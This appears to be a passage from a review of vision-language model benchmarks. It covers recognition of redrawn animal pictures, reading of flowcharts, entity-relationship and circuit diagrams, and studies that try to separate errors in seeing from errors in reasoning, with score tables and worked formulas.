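In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the picture. They started with 800 photographs of animals and used software to redraw each in two ways. One version builds the animal from a grid of keyboard characters, with denser characters for darker areas. The other reduces it to sparse black and white patches that keep the outline. The right answer stays the same, so the model should name a zebra whether it sees the photograph of one or either redrawn version.

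Across 11 models, recognition fell from 78.39% on the photographs to 45.52% on the redrawn pictures. That average hides two very different results.

| Model | Photographs (%) | Black and white patches (%) | Keyboard characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 81.38 | 88.24 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.88 | 72.88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 79.38 | 83.01 | 47.35 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.25 | 77.78 | 0.00 |
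| GPT-5.1 | 78.63 | 85.29 | 44.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.75 | 82.35 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 11 | 78.39 | 76.56 | 14.47 |

Almost all of the drop comes from the pictures made of keyboard characters. On the black and white patches, the average fell by less than 2 points, and six of the 11 models scored higher than they had on photographs. Removing colour, texture and shading therefore did little to lower accuracy. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.5 recognized almost none of the character pictures, while the much older GPT-4o recognized nearly half.

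The photograph scores are an imperfect baseline. Pu and colleagues removed redrawn pictures that people couldn't recognize or that had come out badly, which left about 40% of each set, but the photograph score covers all 800 photographs. The animals in the remaining pictures may be the ones with the clearest shapes. The models might have scored higher than 78% on only the photographs that match those pictures, so the six models' apparent gain from redrawing may be due to the selection.

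Seven people scored 68.57% on a small sample of the character pictures and 71.43% on the patches, while the models' average differed by 62 points between the two sets, so the character pictures expose a specific weakness in the models. That weakness may have little to do with charts, because both redrawn versions still show an animal by resemblance, and neither contains an axis, a legend or an arrow whose meaning the reader has to know. A model can also fail on a character picture by describing it as a page of text, which is what it looks like up close.

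### Changing the style alone

Other tests keep the scene and change its style, with mixed results and mostly small differences. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turned school maths problems into pictures. GPT-4o scored 27.3% on them in the style of a Pixar film and 29.7% in a realistic style, while GLM-4.5V did better with the Pixar style, scoring 28.1% against 25.7%. In *VLind-Bench* (2024), photorealistic pictures, illustrations and cartoons gave similar results on most measures. The exception was a test of whether models answer according to the picture when it contradicts common sense, where LLaVA-NeXT 72B scored 52.4% with photorealistic pictures and 48.0% with cartoons.

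Two other studies found a clearer advantage for realistic pictures. In *LaViSA* (2026), where a picture shows which meaning of an ambiguous sentence is intended, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with photorealistic pictures than with cartoons. *SAVER* (2025) measured how often one-sentence captions mention things that aren't in the picture. On its main measure, GPT-4o's rate was 0.7% for the original pictures, 3.6% for sketches and 6.2% for cartoons.

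Simplifying a picture can also raise accuracy. *More Than Meets the Eye* (He, 2026) used phrases with both a literal and an idiomatic meaning, such as "eye candy". A model read a description of the intended meaning and chose the matching picture out of five. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet together averaged 78.5% with detailed pictures and 91.3% with flat, simplified icons of the same content. Open models rose from 61.8% to 74.2%.

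Unlike VRIQ, this comparison is matched item by item, but the two sets didn't get the same treatment. Three people checked four candidates for each icon, accepted one only if it kept the intended meaning, and ordered new ones if none did. The icons may therefore have been clearer. He also acknowledges that models may be familiar with the flat style. Because most icons resemble what they depict, the result is better evidence about the effect of clutter than about the effect of convention.

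The largest item-by-item test measures the effect of the reverse change, from diagram to photograph. *Lost in Reality* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took 1,580 questions about charts, diagrams and maths figures and placed each figure on pictures of paper, screens and projected slides. The questions stayed as text, and the figures kept their original labels and numbers. All 23 open models did worse on the versions made to look like photographs, by about 12 points on average. The three strongest closed models lost only 1.6 to 4.4 points.

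Software made these pictures, so the team also took 167 real photographs for a sample of 120 questions. The open models lost 12.4 points on the photographs. Much of that loss came from photographs that were sideways or upside down, but every open model also lost 4.6 to 9.1 points on upright ones. The loss on upright photographs is probably slightly overstated, because the team removed those that were as easy to read as the clean figure.

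This test rules out one simple version of the first view, in which models do better on anything that looks like a photograph. If photographs have an advantage, it must come from what they show or from what people ask about them. The test doesn't compare natural with abstract content, because the crumpled pages still show charts.

### An experiment that would settle the point

None of these tests pairs a chart with a photograph of the same quantities. A researcher could make such a pair by photographing six columns of coloured wooden blocks and drawing a bar chart with the same heights and colours. "Which column is the third tallest?" would then have the same answer for both pictures. To test connections, a researcher could pair a photograph of lamps wired to a battery with the matching circuit diagram, and the question could be which lamps go out if one is removed.

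Two versions of each item would still mix up what the picture shows with how it looks. Four versions would separate them:

| | Photograph | Clean digital picture |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | the blocks on a table | a drawing of the blocks |
| Chart | the printed chart, photographed | the chart file |

Comparing the rows shows how much accuracy drops when the task is reading a chart instead of looking at objects, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the photographic look. The analysis can follow *SeePhys Pro* (2026), which presents each physics problem in four versions that move information step by step from the text into the picture, and reports the change in accuracy at each step as well as the share of problems solved in all four.

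For the blocks, let Pᵢ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly from the photograph of the objects and 0 if it doesn't, and let Dᵢ be the same for the chart file. Over N items, the gap in points is

G = (100 / N) × Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Dᵢ),

and the number that matters is G for the model minus G for people. To avoid the problem that people are close to 100% on VRIQ, the builders could try the items on people first and keep a set that is moderately hard for them and equally hard in both versions. The human gap would then be close to zero, and any large gap for a model would be its own.

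Because the wording is identical, guesses based only on the question and the options would add the same amount to both scores. A blank-image test would still be useful, because a model that guesses most answers would score about the same on any two pictures. The pictures should be new and private. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared existing diagrams with freshly drawn ones for the same geometry problems, and its results suggest that familiar diagram styles can inflate scores. All models would also need the same picture size, output limit and access to tools.

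A test of 1,000 pairs would be enough to measure a model's gap to within about 3.4 points, if the model got one version right and the other wrong on 30% of the items. If the first view is right, current models should lose many more points than people do when a bar chart replaces the blocks. If training has closed the gap, they should lose about as many points as people do on bar charts, though they might still lose more on circuit diagrams, which are probably rarer in their training data.

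## What models get wrong in flowcharts and schematic diagrams

To read a flowchart or a wiring diagram, a model has to do four things:

1. Find the elements, such as boxes, icons or transistors, and read their labels.
2. Follow each line from one element to another, including where it bends or crosses other lines.
3. Read the direction of each arrow.
4. Know what the symbols mean by convention. A diamond in a flowchart is a decision, and in many circuit diagrams two crossing wires touch only if there is a dot where they cross.

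A single score usually mixes the skills needed to read a flowchart. *FlowLearn* (2024) separated detecting an arrow from reading its direction by using two kinds of true-or-false statement, one that an arrow exists between two boxes and one that it points from the first box to the second. A model that detects the line but not the arrowhead can judge only the first kind.

Connecting lines are also thin, and arrowheads are small. *EdgeFlow* (2026), a study of flowcharts in industrial engineering, points out that the grid of patches often cuts them into fragments, which makes models more likely to miss connections or get them wrong.

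### One reversed arrow

Suppose a company's flowchart for publishing a leaflet has four boxes and five arrows, and an arrow means that one step has to come before another:

- Draft → Legal check
- Draft → Translation
- Legal check → Translation
- Legal check → Publish
- Translation → Publish

Reversing one arrow in a flowchart can change the answer to a question about it. In a flowchart with an arrow from Legal check to Translation, for example, the steps before the translation might be the draft and the legal check. If reversing that arrow leaves only the draft before the translation, the answer has changed, although the flowchart still makes sense and every box, label and line is where it was.

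A model that reads only the labels gets the same information from both versions. If it gives the same answer for both, it is right on at most one, like the text-only program on VQA v2's paired photographs. Information about how companies usually work might indicate which version is more common, but not which one the model was given.

People make this kind of mistake too. *SketchJudge* (2026), a benchmark for marking hand-drawn diagrams, lists reversed decision branches among the typical errors. It has 234 answers to 50 flowchart problems, about a third of them synthetic.

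### Elements and connections

Models from 2024 were much better at finding elements than at reading the connections between them. Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, tested nine of them on two sets of diagrams. For the first set, software picked two to nine things at random, such as a gorilla, a wagon and a clock, and drew random arrows between them. The second set contained 1,001 real science diagrams on subjects from ecology to geology. Every question had four options, so random guessing would average 25%.

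Some questions were about a diagram's elements and others were about the connections between them. Both kinds included recognition and counting tasks. When asked what the gorilla in one diagram was connected to, GPT-4o wrongly chose the clock and wrote that an arrow between them was visible.

| Accuracy (%) | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Random diagrams: recognise an element | 87.5 | 99.2 |
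| Random diagrams: count elements | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Random diagrams: recognise a connection | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Random diagrams: count connections | 52.6 | 70.2 |
| Diagrams linking related things: recognise a connection | 70.9 | 82.8 |
| Diagrams linking related things: count connections | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| Real diagrams: recognise a connection, no knowledge needed | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| Real diagrams: recognise a connection, knowledge needed | 68.7 | 84.1 |

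The models did better on questions about connections in real diagrams when the question also required knowledge of the subject, although this should have made it harder. Hou and colleagues suspected that the models were recalling what eats what instead of following the arrows. To test this, they generated new diagrams in which arrows joined only things with related names. Recognition of connections rose by 12 points on average, but counting hardly improved. Diagrams that were simply easier to read should have improved both, whereas knowledge can suggest which things are connected but helps little with counting arrows.

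They also edited a food web. GPT-4o named the fish as the predator of krill and counted six food chains. It gave the same answers after they removed all the arrows and after they replaced the arrows with random ones. This test used only one diagram. With the random arrows, the fish was still an acceptable answer, so only the count of food chains was clearly wrong.

Hou and colleagues conclude that models' success on diagrams is largely an illusion created by background knowledge. This seems fair for the weaker models, but it's too strong for GPT-4o. On random diagrams, where background knowledge is useless, GPT-4o recognised 76.6% of the connections, or 69% after correction for guessing. Its score was only 6 points higher when the diagrams linked related things. *CHIMERA*, the later study of Wikipedia diagrams, took up the same idea with mixed results.

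### Flowcharts from 2024 to 2026

*FlowVQA* (Singh, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 22,413 questions about 2,272 flowcharts. GPT-4 made the flowcharts from how-to articles and short programs and wrote most of the questions, and people discarded about half of its drafts. The best model, GPT-4V, scored 68.4% overall. It got 89.0% on facts printed in a box and 81.4% on what comes before or after a decision, but only 46.7% on the structure of the whole flowchart, where the answer is usually a number.

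Some of these questions are guessable. One asks what a man should see after copying a spreadsheet, and anyone who uses a computer might guess the answer, a success message that he dismisses by clicking "OK". The structure questions have no such clues, so guessing may explain part of the difference.

The images were also difficult for small models. Qwen-VL-chat scored at most 38.4% before extra training. The average flowchart was 1,568 pixels wide and 5,327 high, but the model shrank every image to 448 by 448, so each pixel it received covered about 12 pixels of the original height.

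Singh and colleagues then took 1,500 questions that the models had answered correctly and redrew the flowcharts to run from bottom to top. GPT-4V still answered 85.7% correctly and Qwen-VL-chat 76.1%. The researchers interpreted the drop as a bias towards the usual top-to-bottom direction. But accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat after any change to the pictures, because some of the original answers were correct by luck. Redrawing the flowcharts while keeping the top-to-bottom direction would have shown how large that fall was.

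Flowcharts can still be very hard for models. *FlowGen* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a generator that controls the number of boxes, the branching and merging of arrows, and the nesting of groups of boxes. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked three questions about each of 240 FlowGen flowcharts, such as which boxes directly follow box D or how many arrows are on the shortest path between two boxes. Qwen3.5-122B answered 27–29% correctly from the picture and 87.1% when it received the flowchart's source as text instead.

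This comparison is partly unfair. For 124 of the questions, the expected answer was "connectedTo", a name that the source gives to plain unlabelled arrows and that the picture need not show. The model got 123 of these right from the source and none from the picture. Without them, the scores are

from the source: (627 − 123) / (720 − 124) = 85%
from the picture: 196 / (720 − 124) = 33%

so the gap stays above 50 points. (Eleven missing answers could raise the second figure to 35% at most.) The marking was strict, since leaving out one of three boxes made an answer wrong, but partial credit didn't close the gap. The model also ran with its reasoning mode switched off, which may have lowered its score on the pictures.

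The same model scored almost perfectly on 541 program flowcharts and Boolean circuits that Zhang, Wang and colleagues generated. Half of these were flowcharts with 20 to 40 boxes, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. A model running a program on a flowchart follows one path with every step printed on it, but to list everything that leads into a box, it has to check every line that might end there.

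One study tested how much a single arrow matters by editing the flowchart's source text. When the edit changed an arrow that the question depended on, the model almost never gave the original answer, as it should. Changing an arrow elsewhere mostly left the answers the same. A single wrong arrow in a transcription can therefore lead to a wrong answer, even if the rest of the flowchart is transcribed correctly.

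### Database diagrams and their conventions

Database designers draw entity-relationship diagrams to plan what a database will store. One box might stand for customers and another for orders, with a line between them to show that customers place orders. Reading these diagrams relies heavily on the fourth skill, because small differences in drawing have precise meanings.

Ansari, Esmaeilkhani and colleagues (2026), in *ERUnderstand*, tested ten models on 2,960 such diagrams: 740 drawings of 148 designs from textbooks and websites, 179 diagrams of real databases, and 2,041 synthetic ones. The model had to list everything in the diagram in a fixed format. The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the listed items that are right, with recall R, the share of the diagram's items that the model found:

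F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a diagram has 10 connections and a model lists 12, 8 of them correct, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. Ansari and colleagues also gave half credit for some partly correct items.

The table separates models that write out their reasoning before answering from those that don't. "Collected" means the textbook and website designs.

| F1 | Collected, without reasoning | Collected, with reasoning | Synthetic, without reasoning | Synthetic, with reasoning |
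|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Relationships | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary attributes | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Composite attributes | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Weak entities | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Multivalued attributes | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Relationships among three or more entities | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

In entity-relationship diagrams, models found the basic elements reliably, with an F1 of 0.89 to 1.00 for entities. They did much worse on elements whose meaning depends on a drawing convention, such as weak entities and multivalued attributes. A weak entity can be identified only through another entity, as a hotel room's number is unique only within its hotel. The classic notation gives it a double border. A multivalued attribute, such as a customer's phone numbers, has a double outline. The models read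 95.5% of the labels correctly on average, so reading the words wasn't the difficulty.

The collected diagrams are hard for people too. When two annotators independently transcribed 30 of them, their agreement was 0.897 on the same scale, and they had to discuss 21. Because people disagree this much about the correct transcription, 0.9 may be about the highest score a model can reach on those diagrams.

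Ansari and colleagues describe three patterns in the errors. The first is a bias towards nearby elements, in which models invented relationships mostly between entities that were close together and missed those between distant ones. Qwen, for example, reported that "Train" has "Seat Availability", which the diagram didn't show, and missed the drawn link between "Zone" and "Station". People and layout software tend to put connected things side by side, so a model can get many connections right by guessing from nearness, without following a line.

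The second problem is that models rely on names. Ansari and colleagues replaced every label in 200 diagrams with four random letters. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.08, Claude 4.6's by 0.20 and Gemini 3.0 Flash's by 0.65. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which matches the model's items to the correct ones by comparing labels, so a misread letter can lower the score more in "zebc" than in "customer". Stronger evidence comes from how models find the attribute that identifies each record, which designers underline. The models relied largely on names ending in "id" and kept reporting such attributes after the underlines were removed.

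The third pattern is that scores collapse on large diagrams. On 19 diagrams with more than 20 entities and relationships, most models scored below 0.05, though Gemini 2.5 reached 0.695. Scores that low may partly reflect formatting failures rather than misreading, because Ansari and colleagues counted an answer in an invalid format as empty, and a very long answer has more chances to break the format or stop early. But GPT-5.4 Pro's score also fell gradually on the real databases, from 0.918 on diagrams with up to 30 elements to 0.364 on those with 61 to 100, so size matters even without a sudden collapse.

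### Circuits and engineering drawings

*Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026) includes a case study of one circuit, a comparator, which detects which of two voltages is higher. GPT-4o had to list the components and connections shown in a drawing of the circuit. In its best attempt, it found all 11 transistors but labelled 3 as PMOS and 8 as NMOS, when the drawing had 7 PMOS and 4 NMOS. The symbols for the two types often differ only in a small circle or the direction of an arrow. GPT-4o also attached the two input signals to the wrong terminals, so a simulation of its list would have tested a different circuit.

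Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much larger scale in *Knossos and Ariadne*. They used software to draw 19,200 diagrams of six kinds, including circuits and workflows, and kept 1,200 for testing. The model has to list every element and connection in a diagram. Claude Opus 5 reached an F1 of 97.4% on elements, and GPT-5.6 reached 96.8%. The table gives F1 for connections.

| F1 for connections (%) | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 |
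|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 30.5 | 56.9 | 77.0 |
| Workflows | 46.8 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| Natural processes | 43.1 | 96.5 | 89.6 |
| Networks | 43.3 | 51.1 | 91.0 |
| Map routes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Food webs | 16.8 | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| Average | 41.2 | 70.4 | 81.1 |

An average diagram in the set has about 23 connections, so an F1 of 81% means the model misses roughly four and adds roughly four that aren't there. If errors were independent, GPT-5.6 would get a path of three connections right about 53% of the time and a path of five about 35%.

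Scores don't carry over reliably even from one kind of diagram to another. Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 on workflows and natural processes but trails it by 40 points on networks. Food webs are the hardest kind for GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 and the second hardest for Opus 5, although all three models can surely answer many questions about which animals eat which. Background knowledge can be enough to answer one question about krill, but not to work out every arrow in the web.

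Engineering drawings also use part numbers to link a drawing to a table. *Enginuity* (2026) is based on ten US military repair manuals, totaling 6,940 pages, for ground vehicles, aircraft engines and heavy equipment. One of its two tasks uses assembly drawings and their parts tables, and the other uses questions written by an expert. The benchmark uses these manuals because the parts tables provide the answers without extra annotation. But the manuals are public, so models may have seen the tables in training.

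### Failures that remain

The average F1 for connections almost doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. Finding elements and reading labels is close to solved on clean diagrams, and direction no longer seems to be a major problem. GPT-5.6 scored 86.7% both on map routes with one-way arrows and on those with two-way arrows. A model can't reverse a two-way arrow, so if GPT-5.6 often misread direction, it should have done worse on the one-way maps. This test covered only one kind of diagram and included 37 two-way maps. Older models had trouble with direction. On diagrams that showed only which category belongs to which, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.12 when Ansari and colleagues removed the clues in the wording.

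Models still make more errors on dense, tangled diagrams. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4% on the simple diagrams in the set but 76.8% on the difficult ones, which have more connections and more crossing lines. It also scored about 4 points lower where two elements had several connections between them. Models are also still weak on rare conventions, such as relationships among three or more entities, where even the reasoning models in *ERUnderstand* scored below 50% F1.

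Training helps more with diagrams like the training examples than with other diagrams. Guo and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B on 18,000 of their diagrams and had it list the elements first, then the connections of a few elements at a time. Its F1 for connections rose from 46.1% to 91.6%, higher than GPT-5.6's. On real diagrams from another benchmark, its F1 rose from 44.1% to 68.6% for web-like diagrams but only from 49.8% to 53.2% for networks, where GPT-5.6 scored 68.7% without this training. LLaVA-1.5 had shown the same pattern after tuning on charts, tables and maps.

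### Predicting diagram scores from general ones

*HumanEval-V* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores of 22 models on a diagram test with their scores on seven popular benchmarks. The test has 253 programming tasks in which the diagram contains the rule the program must follow. In one task, four drawings show which points of a five-pointed star are joined, and the program has to decide whether two given points should be joined.

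In the setting used for the comparison, the model described the diagram in words and GPT-4o wrote the program from the description. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed every check. None of the five commercial models solved any task without the diagram, which shows that they weren't solving tasks by guessing. GPT-4o solved 96.5% of the tasks from descriptions written by people and 40.5% from its own, so programming wasn't the obstacle.

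| Score (%) | AI2D | MM-Vet | MMMU | HumanEval-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.2 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.8 | 66.9 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 92.3 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 91.1 | 57.6 | 50.7 | 8.8 |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the correlations with other benchmarks are low. For the order of the models, this depends on the benchmark. Rank the n models on both tests and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. The rank correlation is then

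ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For AI2D, the benchmark of school science diagrams, Σd² is 1,376 and ρ is 0.22. For MMMU, a test of university subjects, ρ is 0.82, and for MM-Vet, a general test that includes everyday photographs, it is 0.84 (over the 21 models with a score). Two very weak models, which come last on everything, raise all three figures. Without them, ρ is 0.76 for MMMU, 0.78 for MM-Vet and about zero for AI2D.

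AI2D, the only one of the three benchmarks made entirely of diagrams, was the worst at predicting how models rank on HumanEval-V, a diagram test. AI2D's multiple-choice questions test knowledge of science, and GPT-3.5 could answer many of them without the pictures. Most of the 22 models also score between 77% and 94% on it, which makes them hard to rank. Its scores come from both leaderboards and developers' reports, so the settings may differ. MMMU and MM-Vet may predict the ranking better because, like HumanEval-V, they favor models that reason well in general, whatever the picture shows.

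MMMU scores are much less useful for predicting what share of diagram tasks a model will solve. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and GPT-4o mini score within 0.6 points of one another on MMMU, but they solved 37.3%, 11.0% and 24.6% of the diagram tasks, respectively.

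## Whether the errors lie in seeing or in reasoning

A model that gets a diagram question wrong may have misread the diagram, or read it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model is given the leaflet flowchart and lists only the draft as a step before the translation. It may have missed the arrow from the legal check, or it may have detected the arrow and still left the legal check out of its answer.

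The view that photograph scores overstate models' ability depends on models often misreading abstract images. If models often miss lines, arrows and small marks, a photograph score overstates how well they see, because few questions about photographs depend on such details. If they see abstract images well enough but reason badly about them, the kind of picture matters less, and hard questions about photographs should show the same weakness.

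*Vision Language Models Are Blind*, a 2024 paper, attributed the models' errors to poor vision. It used drawings so simple that the questions, such as whether two circles overlap, seemed to need hardly any reasoning. Most diagram questions need both seeing and reasoning, and several later studies have tried to separate the two.

### Describing each picture first

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of abstract puzzles. Mini-ARC shows pairs of small coloured grids that all follow one rule, which the solver applies to a new grid. Bongard-LOGO shows drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and the solver decides which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows six scenes with different objects and a board that may light up, and the solver predicts what the board will do with other objects.

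The team compared two ways of solving the puzzles. In the usual one, the model gets all the pictures and then gives an answer. In the two-stage version, a model first describes each picture separately, so that no description can draw on comparisons between them. A model then gets the descriptions along with the pictures and looks for the rule.

| Puzzles | Model | Solved in one stage (%) | Solved in two stages (%) | One-stage errors blamed on seeing |
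|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 | 39 of 44 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 | 32 of 38 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 | 32 of 38 |

For the last column, the researchers read the models' reasoning on a sample of 50 or 100 tasks. They concluded that perception is what mainly limits the models, and that these benchmarks may understate how well the models reason.

The column overstates how much better sight would help, because the researchers assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misread a grid and would have missed the rule anyway, the failure still counts as a seeing error. In their two-stage results, roughly half of the tasks that no longer failed at seeing then failed at reasoning. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions cut seeing errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the model solved only 7 more tasks. On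 Bongard-LOGO, seeing errors fell by 19 and reasoning errors rose by 8.

### How much reasoning goes into a description

Wang, Huang and colleagues argue that the gains can only come from better perception, since each description covers a single picture. This is too strong, because describing a picture can include some of the reasoning. They prompted the model to attend to features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, and the puzzles' rules are about those features. A model that describes a grid as a green L-shape with a yellow square at its corner, rather than cell by cell, has already picked out what the rule moves or rotates, which is a good part of solving the puzzle.

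They point out that people find the same kind of puzzle much harder as rows of numbers than as a coloured grid. The numbers leave nothing out, so people lose only the automatic grouping of cells into objects. It seems right to call that grouping perception in people, who do it without effort, but it is less clear what to call it in a model that has to work it out in words. An exact list of cell colours would have been a useful control, because it gives all the visual information without grouping the cells. The two-stage version also gives the model more text to work with, which may help regardless of what the text contains.

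ACRE is a cleaner case because a description of one scene can't reveal which object lights the board. LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.5% when it worked from its own descriptions and 82.5% when it worked from GPT-4o's, close to the 93.0% that GPT-4o reached alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had a good account of the scenes. The smaller gain from its own descriptions, from 22.0% to 34.5%, is weaker evidence. ACRE questions have three possible answers, so if the score counts single questions, 34.5% is about the level of guessing.

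Other failures go away when only the prompt changes. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures with a nonsense name, which might both contain a small, a large and a small shape in a row. The model then chose which of two new pictures should get the name, one with the same pattern in new shapes or one with the old shapes in a different pattern. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same pattern 32% of the time when it answered directly and 83% when the prompt told it to think step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 43% to 100%. Both models must have seen the sizes and colours well enough to find the pattern, but they often didn't use it when they answered directly.

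The task has no strictly correct answer, so a low score shows a preference for familiar objects, not necessarily an inability. Seeing still affected the choice. The score of the small model Gemma-4-E4B fell from about 75% to about 50% when the researchers slightly varied the colours and sizes, keeping red shapes red and small shapes small.

### Reading an arrow from inside a model

Studying a model's internal states can show whether information about the picture got into the model at all. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows and tested mainly Qwen3-VL-8B on them. The model named the colour of a shape correctly 95.5% of the time and could tell whether two shapes were connected 81.2% of the time. It scored 53.9% on the direction of an arrow, where chance is 50%, and three other small models scored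 between 49.5% and 50.0%.

The researchers then trained linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier. It takes the model's vector h for one patch of the picture or one word of the question, at one layer of the network, and computes

scores = W h + b,

with one score for each possible answer. The highest score wins. Training adjusts only the weights W and b and leaves the model itself alone. Because the probe can do little more than add up weighted numbers, success suggests that the information is already there in a fairly accessible form.

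Probes can take shortcuts too. In a pilot run, a probe for the colour of shape A was right every time on some patches because it output whatever colour the patch contained, whether or not the patch showed A. The team therefore added diagrams without A, for which the right output was "none", and tested the probes on layouts that were not in the training data.

The probes could read the arrow's direction at better than chance, though the model mostly could not report it. The signal was weak in the vision encoder and became clearer in the language part of the model, at the words of the question that name the two shapes. The same gap between probes and answers appeared on flowcharts, where the model's answers about direction were right exactly 50% of the time.

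Some of these above-chance results are weak evidence. For patches of the picture, the team took the best position in each layer and compared its accuracy with 50%. On 200 test diagrams, a probe performing at chance has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of 100 independent positions would reach about 59% by luck. This kind of luck is a less plausible explanation for the rise at the words that name the shapes.

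Even a probe that was always right would show only that the information is present, as it is in the pixels, and not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses a feature, Yoshida and colleagues took the vectors from which a probe could read it, replaced them with an average vector, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing vectors at random positions. For the colour of a box in a flowchart, the drop was up to 77 points larger. The test couldn't show anything about the direction of an arrow, because the model was already guessing. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information, since the information may be spread over several positions or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

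The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores on direction. The options for the direction of the edge between A and B were "forward" and "backward", with neither word defined. The model could have detected the arrow correctly and still answered wrongly because nothing specified that "forward" meant from A to B. But it also scored only 55.9% on whether there was a path from A to B, a clear question, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

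If the result holds, small models misread arrows partly because the language component doesn't use the information it receives from the image encoder. Liu and colleagues found something similar with CLIP. When they left its vectors unchanged and trained the rest of the model on charts, the model read charts much better. Training on diagrams could therefore reduce such errors far more than a better encoder would.

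### Right answers after wrong descriptions

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared natural and abstract puzzles in VRIQ and also tried to separate seeing from reasoning item by item. Their diagnostic set, DiagVRIQ, contains 209 of the natural-image puzzles: 98 grids, 51 odd-one-out puzzles and 60 sequences. The model first describes the picture as if to someone who can't see it, then solves the puzzle in the same response. GPT-5.2 checks the description for correctness against the picture and a human-checked description.

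The share of right answers then splits into two terms:

P(right) = P(description right) × P(right given a right description) + P(description wrong) × P(right given a wrong description).

The paper reports everything except the last factor, which follows from the others. Claude Opus 5 solved 90.9% of the puzzles, 85.6% of its descriptions passed, and it was right 91.1% of the time when they did. After a description judged wrong, it was therefore right

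(0.909 − 0.856 × 0.911) / (1 − 0.856) = 0.90,

or 90% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 13%. The counts of puzzles show how few cases some of these figures rest on.

| Model | Right after a correct description | Right after a description judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
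| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

The three older models did no better than guessing after a wrong description, so their descriptions are a useful sign of whether they saw what mattered. The two newest models answered almost equally well whether their descriptions were right or wrong, so they must have got the information they needed from somewhere other than the description.

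Mistakes by the judge can't explain this. It disagreed with human markers on about 13 of Opus 5's 209 descriptions. Even if it had wrongly rejected all 13, and all 13 had led to right answers, Opus 5 would still have solved 14 of the remaining 17 puzzles. More likely, many descriptions failed over a detail that didn't affect the answer. The model also had the picture when it chose its answer, and it may have worked out the solution in hidden reasoning before it wrote the description.

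The diagnostic can also count errors in seeing as errors in reasoning. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues stress that the strongest models still get 9–12% of the puzzles wrong after a correct description. But they told the judge to accept small omissions and to ignore whether a description contained enough information to solve the puzzle, so a description could pass without the one detail on which the rule depends.

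Supplying a complete description is a better test. When the team gave GPT-4o the checked descriptions along with the pictures, its errors fell from 32 to 25. Most of the remaining errors were probably in reasoning, since the descriptions covered every panel and answer option. Weaker models gained more where their own descriptions had been poor. For example, LLaVA-1.6 rose from 25.0% to 66.7% on sequences. The team didn't run this test on Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

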